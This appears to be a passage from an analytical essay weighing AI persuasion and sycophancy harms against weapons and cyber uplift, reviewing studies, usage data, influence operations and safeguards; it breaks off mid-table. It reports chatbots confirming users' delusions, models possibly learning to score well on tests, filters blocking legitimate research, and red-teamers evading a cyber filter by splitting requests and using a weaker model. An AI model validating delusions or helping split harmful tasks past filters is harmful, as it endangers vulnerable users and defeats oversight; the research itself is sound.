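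Personalization had little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods, including training models on participants' demographics, politics and explanations of their views, and none added more than one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

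These results don't settle whether personalization matters when someone has confided in a chatbot for months. An earlier study that Akbulut and colleagues cite found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive. A chatbot with memory might know about a divorce, a debt or a quarrel with a brother, details far more useful to a manipulator than age and party affiliation.

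A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in their views. At that rate, a 10-point shift a month before an election would shrink to about 4 points by election day, if nothing else changed people's minds.

A real campaign would also have to get people to talk to the chatbot. Participants in these experiments were paid, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in the election studies knew the AI would try to persuade them. Voters at home could ignore it, and would also hear from the other side. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that one research team estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods currently scale better. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real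 problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results soon. The experiments don't contradict this, because they measure the effect on people who are already engaging with the chatbot.

A field experiment on Reddit suggests that AI influence can be weaker outside the laboratory. In *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), researchers invited users who had posted abusive comments to talk with a chatbot that encouraged better behavior. About 12% responded, and 893 people took part, including a control group that didn't chat. In the conversations the researchers read closely, 21% of participants reflected on their behavior to some extent, and some expressed remorse. But talking with a chatbot made no significant difference to how abusive participants' comments were over the next month.

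This trial used models from 2023 and early 2024 and divided participants among six groups, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Giving up a habit is also harder than changing an answer on a survey. Still, the trial is a reason not to treat a good conversation, or a sincere statement at the end of one, as evidence of a change in behavior.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report effects that lasted at least 14 days. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a 9-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. For four other scenarios, they talked with a different chatbot that avoided moral questions.

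The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings in the lenient condition had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and were 6.8 at follow-up. In the strict condition, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but data were available for only 26 people. Ratings of the control scenarios barely changed. The changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger with time.

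A weakness of their design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Suppose someone's opinion of a scenario varies between 3 and 5 from day to day. If they first give it a 3, the chatbot will argue for a higher rating, and their next rating will probably be higher whatever the chatbot says. The control scenarios started at an average of about 5.4, so they had little room to drift in this way. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random for every scenario would have been better.

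The comparison also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a scenario for several minutes, because the control conversations were about something else. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't notice the persuasion, but someone can notice that a salesperson is trying to persuade them and still find the salesperson convincing.

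The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. People may therefore have changed how they rated an act without changing their minds about the punishment. Even if the finding holds up in a larger sample, it concerns small changes in judgments about strangers, which are very different from changes in how someone treats their family.

### Flattery and loneliness in ordinary use

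In all these experiments, a researcher told the chatbot what to make people believe or do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, comes closer to the case of the man with the plotting relatives because it tests the effect of a chatbot agreeing with what a user already thinks. Its 2025 version reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants got either sycophantic or less agreeable replies about a conflict with another person, which in one experiment came from their own lives.

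Sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These results provide experimental support for the claim that user approval can reward a harmful trait. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the exchange, and someone who is unwilling to apologize then may still do so later.

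A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, published in 2025, randomly assigned 981 participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. It also assigned them to have personal conversations, have impersonal ones or choose their own topics. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with a free choice of topic, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Participants using voice initially seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those using text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

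People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the trial doesn't show that heavy use was the cause. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, while participants decided how much time to spend. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it also couldn't show whether they would have been better off without one.

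### How influence trials differ from uplift trials

Most of the influence studies have much larger samples than Hong and colleagues' 153-person laboratory trial, though Teng and colleagues' sample is smaller. A short online conversation costs little, whereas a laboratory trial needs staff, equipment and weeks of each participant's time. The larger influence studies can therefore detect small average effects, but those effects are far removed from the harm of interest. Changing one's mind about a fictional supplement isn't a step toward psychosis, whereas someone making a virus would have to grow cells.

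An uplift trial also has an obvious comparison, which is the same task with ordinary tools. Influence trials use various comparisons, and each answers a different question:

| Study | Comparison | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Cards arguing for the same option | Right after the conversation |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No persuasive conversation | One month |
| Teng and colleagues | A chat about something else | 14–16 days |
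| Foote and colleagues | No chat | One month |
| Cheng and colleagues | A less agreeable AI | Right after the exchange |
| MIT and OpenAI | Other forms of the same chatbot | Four weeks |

When the concern is a propagandist using AI, the relevant comparison is the material that person could have produced without it, so cards or a written message are a reasonable control. A better-designed chatbot, as in Cheng and colleagues' study, is the relevant comparison when the concern is a product defect.

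Ethics limits influence trials more than uplift trials. Uplift trials can use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, but no safe substitute for a delusion will reliably respond to a chatbot in the same way. Akbulut and colleagues chose small financial and health decisions because causing real harm would be indefensible. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

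For similar reasons, experiments often leave out the people at greatest risk. Teng and colleagues recruited healthy young adults, and Akbulut and colleagues leave the manipulation of vulnerable people to future research. Testers can partly fill this gap by giving a simulated user a delusion and checking whether the chatbot reinforces it. This measures the model's propensity to reinforce delusions, but it can't show whether doing so makes people ill.

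Average effects can also hide rare, severe ones. Suppose one in 1,000 users would have a serious mental health crisis anyway, and an overly agreeable chatbot raises the rate to two in 1,000. If each additional crisis adds 40 points to a person's score on a 100-point distress scale, the average rises by only 0.04 points. If scores have a typical standard deviation of 20, researchers would need about 3.9 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. If they counted crises instead, they would need about 23,500 per group.

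Even that is more people than took part in all nine of Google DeepMind's studies. So a trial that finds no average change in well-being is almost no evidence against an increase in rare crises. For a chatbot with 500 million users, the increase in this example would mean another 500,000 people in crisis.

### A trial that could inform a release

A better trial would test whether removing a suspected cause of harm helps. A company could randomly assign consenting users to its current chatbot or to a version that agrees with them less readily. Neither version would have a hidden goal. If the company first checked the new version for problems such as coldness toward people in distress, participants would face no more risk than ordinary customers. A third group of people who don't yet use chatbots could wait several months for access, which would show whether chatbot use as a whole does harm.

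The trial should last for months and measure what happens outside the chat. Participants could report on their sleep, work and contact with friends, and could let a relative answer questions. Clinicians who didn't know which version someone had used would assess possible crises. People will probably dislike the less agreeable version more, and some will switch to a competitor. The researchers should still follow them and count them in their original group, or the results will cover only those who didn't mind being contradicted.

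A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit 47,000 people, which a university would struggle to do. A smaller trial could focus on people with a history of psychosis or a recent crisis, under medical supervision and with rules for stopping early. If 4% of them would have another crisis with the current chatbot and 2% with the less agreeable one, about 1,140 people per arm would be enough to detect the difference.

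The company would also record how often each version validated false beliefs, encouraged isolation or used manipulative tactics. If certain replies tended to come before a crisis, and the version that gave fewer of them led to fewer crises, the company would have some evidence that those replies are a warning sign. It could then test the next model for them before release. Without that link to outcomes, a propensity test can only show that one model behaves better than another, and the company would have to guess how much the difference matters.

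Deliberate persuasion needs a separate trial. Testers should tune the model for persuasion as a propagandist would, compare its effect with what the propagandist could achieve without AI, and let the people it contacts ignore it. If a conversation moved opinions by 10 points but only 12% of people replied, as happened on Reddit, the average effect on everyone contacted would be 1.2 points.

Because a company can't run a months-long trial before every update, it could instead set a maximum rate for harmful replies, test each model against it in simulated conversations, and then release the model to a small share of users while a comparison group keeps using the old one. It would expand the release only if serious cases didn't rise by more than a limit set in advance.

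## How often each kind of harm appears in real use

People who would reserve severe-risk frameworks for uplift worry most about a rare catastrophe, while people who see harmful influence as a product defect worry most about smaller harms that may be happening every day. Trials don't show how many people face each harm outside the study, so they can't be used to decide which should come first. Developers' records of real use give rates for some kinds of influence, but mostly individual cases for uplift.

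### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time (cited in Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026), so even a small percentage represents many people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
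|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total. The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected in a year. The annual total for signs of psychosis or mania could range from 560,000, if the same people showed them every week, to 29 million, if different people did each week.

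These figures describe the users' condition, regardless of what ChatGPT said to them. The man who believes his relatives are plotting against him would count in the first row whether ChatGPT agreed with him or urged him to see a doctor. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with this many users will have some who are in crisis. Even if the rate were higher than in the general population, that wouldn't show that ChatGPT was the cause, since people already in distress may seek it out.

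To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, we would at least need to know how often it replied badly. OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it gave no starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also published absolute scores on a test, in which the new model behaved as intended 92% of the time and its predecessor 27%. But it had chosen the test conversations because models tend to fail on them. We can't tell from either result how many of the 560,000 people had a delusion reinforced.

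### How often Claude reinforced false beliefs

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic and two elsewhere, analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked at what the chatbot did as well as how the user was feeling. They consider a conversation disempowering if it moves someone toward false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion.

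| Type of distortion | What counts as severe | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

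The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing it by the previous column would not give the share of severe cases that led to harm. It probably also understates the problem, because a user who acts on a false belief may never tell Claude.

The analysis was mostly automated. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as technical work, and any in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated severe still counts as a match. The rates of severe cases could therefore be quite inaccurate.

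Many of the conversations resembled the one about the plotting relatives. Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who described conspiracies involving family members, colleagues or intelligence agencies. It usually distorted reality by validating what users already believed, and it rarely invented claims outright. Users tended to seek this validation and build on it, and most of these conversations escalated. Some users then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who acted still held the belief afterward.

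The rates also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. A companion app could have a much higher overall rate than Claude even if its model behaved no worse, because more of its conversations would be about relationships.

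Sharma and colleagues calculate that if Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion. They also found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential higher than average, which is evidence from real use that training on approval can reward harmful agreement. Across more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, such potential became more common, but the people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

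### Errors in counting rare events

OpenAI compares its detectors to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, because there are so many more healthy people to get wrong. The following invented scenarios would both produce OpenAI's 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
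|---|---|---|
| Users who really show signs | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Detector finds 80% of them | 320,000 | 512,000 |
| Other users it flags by mistake | 240,000 | 48,000 |
| Total flagged | 560,000 | 560,000 |

In scenario A, the detector wrongly flags only 0.03% of unaffected users, yet 43% of its flags are false alarms. The true number could be much higher or lower than the published one, and a small change to the detector could look like a change in users' mental health.

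Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) took a narrower approach in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They built detectors for eight chatbot behaviors that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. Four are claims to have human traits, such as emotions or a body. The other four are asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake, presenting itself as a substitute for people, promising to agree with the user no matter what, and encouraging the user to violate someone's privacy. The detectors use only the chatbot's replies, so the method doesn't require guessing the user's state of mind.

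Their best system picks out suspicious replies with a classifier that needs little compute, then checks them with a language model. Averaged over the eight behaviors, 86% of its flags on human-labeled replies were correct, and it found 76% of the real cases. But real cases made up a much larger share of those test replies than of ordinary traffic, so a larger share of its flags would probably be wrong in everyday use.

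The detectors flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of a sample of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. The two-stage system flagged 1.5%, and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. The two-stage system is supposed to flag a reply only if the language model also flags it, so one of those figures is probably wrong unless the language model's answers varied a lot between runs. Akpinar and colleagues don't offer their figures as estimates of how common these behaviors are.

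The way flags cluster within conversations is more informative. In a collection of chats involving delusions, the two-stage system flagged 14.9% of replies. After a chatbot had encouraged attachment once, its next reply was about seven times as likely as an average reply to do so again. Developers could use these clusters to decide which conversations need attention, though nobody has yet shown that the clusters predict harm. The eight behaviors also leave out the simplest form of the problem. The detectors would find nothing if a chatbot confirmed every detail of the relatives' plot without claiming to be human or promising to agree forever.

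### Cybercrime and fraud

Developers learn about deliberate misuse mainly by investigating suspicious accounts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (October 2025) described attackers adding AI to the tools they already used, for example to improve parts of their malware. Anthropic (September 2026) described more advanced use, in which operators ranging from state services to individuals used software that automates each step of an attack. The companies investigated different users, so the difference between the reports doesn't establish a trend, but it is consistent with the rapid improvement in models over that year.

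Uplift can also cause frequent, smaller harms, such as fraud. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, held workshops with 43 specialists in online safety, who thought generative AI was greatly increasing the speed and scale of attacks and letting less skilled people attempt them. They also expected it to help defenders detect scams. Scams already cost victims billions of dollars a year, so even a small percentage increase would be a large loss. But the specialists were describing what they see at work, so we can't tell from their accounts how much of this money victims would have lost without AI.

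Case reports have the same limitation. A company that bans a hundred fraudsters learns something about their methods, but not how many others it missed, how much the fraudsters stole or how well they would have done without AI. A larger collection of cases doesn't solve this. Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database has indexed more than 1,200 incidents since 2020, but it relies on journalists, so it favors newsworthy events. A rise in entries could reflect more harm or more reporters covering AI.

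### Influence operations and their reach

Covert propaganda campaigns are the best-documented cases of people using AI to influence others. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform) to 6.

| OpenAI's report | Campaign | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several, including Russian, Chinese and Iranian ones | None above 2 |
| June 2026 | Chinese posts about data centers, technology and tariffs | 1 |
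| October 2026 | Iranian comments on social media | 2 |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles under false names | 4 |
| October 2026 | Russian campaign in Latin America | 5 |

The 2024 ratings come from The Record. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these campaigns for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI didn't solve the campaigns' main problem, reaching an audience. The June campaigns had the same problem. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found that most of their posts got little or no response.

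The two campaigns with the highest ratings got around it by fooling real institutions. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The Russian operators ran a fake research center whose Latin American employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. The story reached Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The Russian campaign was the first that OpenAI had rated as high as 5, according to *OpenAI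 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

But a high rating for reach doesn't mean that AI contributed much. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to produce fake material. It probably made more difference to the Iranian articles, by giving the propagandists capability uplift. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026) that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write text that legitimate outlets would publish.

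The scale also measures how far a message traveled, not whether it changed anyone's mind. For example, the Polish politician may well have already wanted to keep out Bandera's admirers before hearing about the school in Peru.

### The cases that companies don't see or don't publish

A company can report only the misuse it detects, and the most careful users are the hardest to detect. OpenAI caught the Russian operators partly because they had described their own work to ChatGPT. Those descriptions were unreliable, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Someone who reveals less, or runs an open model on their own computers, may leave no trace with any developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of the work.

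In another case, OpenAI rated the public part of a campaign as a weak 2. Covert activity can look the same from outside whether it succeeds or fails, and OpenAI said it had too little evidence to judge the covert part of this campaign, which included social engineering.

Companies also choose what to count and publish. OpenAI released its mental health estimates along with news that its models had improved, and a report about banned propagandists shows the company doing its job. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a company with worse results could publish nothing, so published rates may come disproportionately from companies that think theirs are tolerable. The study of Claude conversations is somewhat reassuring because Anthropic let its own researchers publish unflattering findings about its product.

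### Rare catastrophes and frequent harms

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of harm compare. Suppose chatbots' influence on their users causes 1,000 additional deaths a year. Suppose also that a successful attack with an engineered pathogen would kill 10 million people, and that AI raises the annual chance of such an attack by p. All these numbers are invented. The expected losses are equal when

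p × 10,000,000 = 1,000

which makes p 1 in 10,000.

| Annual chance of an attack added by AI | Expected deaths per year from attacks | Deaths per year from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Two people who agree about everything except p could reach opposite conclusions, and experience so far can't settle which of them is right. Even if there has been no such attack in the four years since ChatGPT's release, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual chance as high as 53%. The record also comes mostly from models much weaker than today's.

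Uplift trials provide only part of the answer because the harm AI adds also depends on how likely an attack was to succeed without it. Suppose five groups a year seriously attempt an attack, and AI triples each group's chance of success. If that chance was 1 in 50,000 without AI, AI adds 1 in 5,000 to the annual probability of a successful attack, or 2,000 expected deaths. If it was 1 in 5 million, AI adds only 20 expected deaths. The uplift ratio, U, is 3 in both cases, so even with a perfect trial, estimates of expected deaths could still differ by a factor of 100.

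People who are unsure of p can average over its possible values. Someone who gives equal weight to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 should expect about 5,000 deaths a year from attacks, nearly all of them because of the higher estimate. This calculation is a serious argument for guarding against catastrophes that probably won't happen, but the higher estimate may have little evidence behind it.

Counting only deaths also makes the catastrophe look worse relative to the frequent harms. If chatbots also made 500,000 people seriously ill each year, and we counted each illness as a hundredth of a death, the frequent harms would rise to the equivalent of 6,000 deaths a year. AI would then have to add 6 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an attack for the expected losses to be equal.

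Spending the next dollar on the harm with the larger total isn't always best. If both totals were 1,000 deaths a year, halving the deaths from influence would save 500 lives a year, while cutting the added risk of an attack by a tenth would save 100 on average.

A chatbot that persuaded a head of state to start a war would cause a rare catastrophe through influence, so prioritizing catastrophes does not mean prioritizing uplift alone.

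### Data that would narrow the dispute

For influence, the most useful figure would be the share of conversations with a delusional user in which the chatbot affirmed the delusion. Companies could publish it alongside their detectors' error rates on ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues have made their classification prompts public, so other developers could apply the same definitions. With users' consent, researchers could also follow the same people for months and compare their medical records with those of similar people who don't use chatbots. That would help show whether distress came before or after heavy use.

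Investigators could estimate how many cases of fraud and propaganda no one has found, with a method much like the one ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer finds 40 campaigns, an outside team independently finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer found a third of the outside team's campaigns, so its 40 are probably about a third of all campaigns, which would make the total about 120. The two teams have found 60 between them, so about 60 would remain undetected. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to catch the same careless operators, so police and banks should also record the use of AI in cases that began with a victim's complaint.

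The chance of a catastrophe will stay uncertain, but more data could narrow the range of estimates. Developers could tell a government agency in confidence how many people sought help with weapons, how many had money, materials or training, and how far they got. Combined with uplift trials and the history of past weapons programs, those reports would improve estimates of the number of attempts and their chance of success. If the credible values of p ran from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000, instead of from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, expected deaths from attacks would exceed the 1,000 from influence at every value in the range.

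## Which safeguards work for which channel

A developer can protect people against both kinds of harm without deciding which is larger. But the two mostly need different safeguards, because keeping weapons knowledge from strangers does little to protect a user whose chatbot keeps agreeing with them.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge from most people

Safeguards against uplift are based on the premise that only a small part of what a model knows is dangerous and few people need that part, so a developer can withhold it from nearly everyone with a tolerable loss of usefulness. The premise is more plausible for virology than for hacking, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

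The simplest safeguard is training the model to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests without special instructions, and to 99.53% with the standing instructions from Anthropic's own app. These are averages over single requests, and an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 phrasings of a request would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful reply without the instructions and a 9% chance with them.

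Filters work separately from the model. An input filter checks what the user sends, and an output filter checks what the model writes. Anthropic's filter for cyberattacks has two stages. A small classifier called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything related to hacking to a separate language model, and the results from both determine whether the filter blocks the conversation.

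When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead in most of Anthropic's products. In cyber tests, the filter triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. The filter therefore removes the extra uplift that Fable 5.1 would have given an attacker, but not the uplift that Opus 4.8 already gives.

Outside contractors had little success getting past the filter. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 without getting a complete, working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by splitting the job into requests that each looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own, in which case Fable added little. Still, a filter that checks one conversation at a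 time can't detect a plan spread across several.

Filters also block legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's broad biology blocks by about 85% but still barred virology and toxicology. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws, since defenders usually have it. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique, so some honest researchers will still be blocked.

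Monitoring can catch misuse that refusals and filters miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after replying and assigns the conversation a priority for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

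If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, the method would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, because it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Reviewers would therefore depend heavily on the priority scores. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count misuse that both miss. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

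All these measures depend on the security of the model's weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring and retrain it not to refuse.

### One model with two levels of access

Vetted access lets a developer keep knowledge from the public while still giving it to the people who need it. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic released one model as Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for approved organizations. Those doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences and Cyber Verification Programs. Mowshowitz notes that Mythos differs from Fable only in its more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

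Limiting access to vetted users suits uplift because a company can check some of what matters, such as whether a vaccine laboratory has premises, staff and a record of published work. Vetting can fail if an approved employee turns malicious or someone steals their password, but far fewer people can then misuse the model than if everyone had access.

Vetting does much less to prevent harmful influence, because a company can't screen out everyone who might later become ill. The two versions also share the same weights, so removing the biology filter probably wouldn't change how readily the model agrees with a frightened user.

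The product's standing instructions matter more. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout 60% of the conversations without instructions and 94% with the instructions from Anthropic's app. The margins of error were 14 and 7 percentage points, so the improvement is clear but its size is uncertain. Someone in distress may therefore be safer in Anthropic's app than in another company's app that uses the same model without similar instructions.

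Long conversations were much harder for the model than single messages. Without instructions, it gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm. At that rate, if failures were independent, about 87% of 20-reply conversations would contain no failure. The actual figure was 60%, partly because the test conversations were deliberately difficult and graded by a different standard. But Anthropic's reviewers also found that, in long conversations generally, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

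### Protecting the person in the conversation

Safeguards against harmful influence have to change how the model treats its user. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to better recognize distress and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that might be related to distress. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. OpenAI then trained the model and measured how often its replies fell short of the guides.

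In OpenAI's published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. Training a model to reply this way targets sycophancy where agreement could be especially dangerous.

OpenAI also changed the product around the model. It moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and it suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the company introduced parental controls in September 2025, including safety notifications to parents. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a forthcoming "trusted contact" feature, which would let an adult user choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user might need support.

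OpenAI measured the October update in three ways. The table shows the reduction in undesired replies. The middle column comes from the published test scores.

| Subject | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) | 39% |
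| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests measured, but the clinicians were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, so the columns can't show which method was stricter. The automated scores may be high partly because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to define a good reply. The model may have learned to score well on the tests more than to help people.

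Clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies as desirable or undesirable. They agreed 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. Two raters who each approved 75% of replies at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The clinicians agreed more often than that, so their ratings carry information, but a model can't satisfy all of them when they disagree.

All three methods measure the quality of replies, not what happened to users afterward. OpenAI gave no separate results for routing, break reminders or parental notifications, so any of them could be useful or nearly useless. An unneeded reminder wastes only a few seconds of a user's time, whereas a filter that wrongly blocks a biologist's question may waste a day of work.

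### Warning people about persuasion

Another way to protect people is to tell them what the chatbot is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Each person discussed a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. The researchers measured support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

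| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's position, method and instruction to hide its goal | 6.3 points |

Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference on its own, probably because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Disclosing the chatbot's intent cut persuasion by about half. People who saw that disclosure argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

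Companion-chatbot laws require reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. These results are a reason to doubt that such reminders will reduce influence much, but they don't test the laws directly, because the conversations studied were short and political.

The remaining shift of 6.3 points is substantial, though the researchers had picked issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. The benefit might fade as people get used to the warnings. It might also be larger outside the study, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, while people at home could read the disclosure and leave. The main practical problem is that somebody has to disclose the intent truthfully, which a covert propagandist won't do.

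For that propagandist, the safeguards against uplift are more relevant. In Anthropic's tests of influence operations, Fable 5.1 helped with a campaign's legitimate messages but refused to plan coordinated posts or invent account histories to make the accounts look independent. This compromise is reasonable because refusing to write the messages would also mean refusing ordinary campaign staff. But these refusals only make the campaign harder to disguise, and its messages remain just as persuasive.

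An intent disclosure doesn't suit sycophancy either. If a chatbot agrees with its user because training rewarded agreement, there may be no hidden instruction to reveal. A company could warn users that its chatbot tends to take their side, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test a warning like that.

Their experiment is also unusual because university researchers ran it and published their data. OpenAI measured the reductions in ChatGPT's undesired replies itself, although outside clinicians did some of the rating. Anthropic produced all the figures for Claude's refusals, its handling of distress and its ability to flag misuse. The jailbreak tests are somewhat more independent, but Anthropic hired the testers, reviewed transcripts of the apparent successes and published the results.

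### One conversation, two sets of safeguards

Suppose the man who believes his mother and brother are plotting against him tells a chatbot that the proof is on his brother's phone. He asks how to break into it without his brother noticing, and adds that he will confront him on Saturday. A cyber filter would look for the request about the phone, while a distress detector would look for signs of delusion. The chatbot could respond in several ways:

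| Reply | Help with the phone | Effect on the belief and the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to explain how to break in, but agrees that he needs proof and should act before his brother does | Withheld | Reinforces both |
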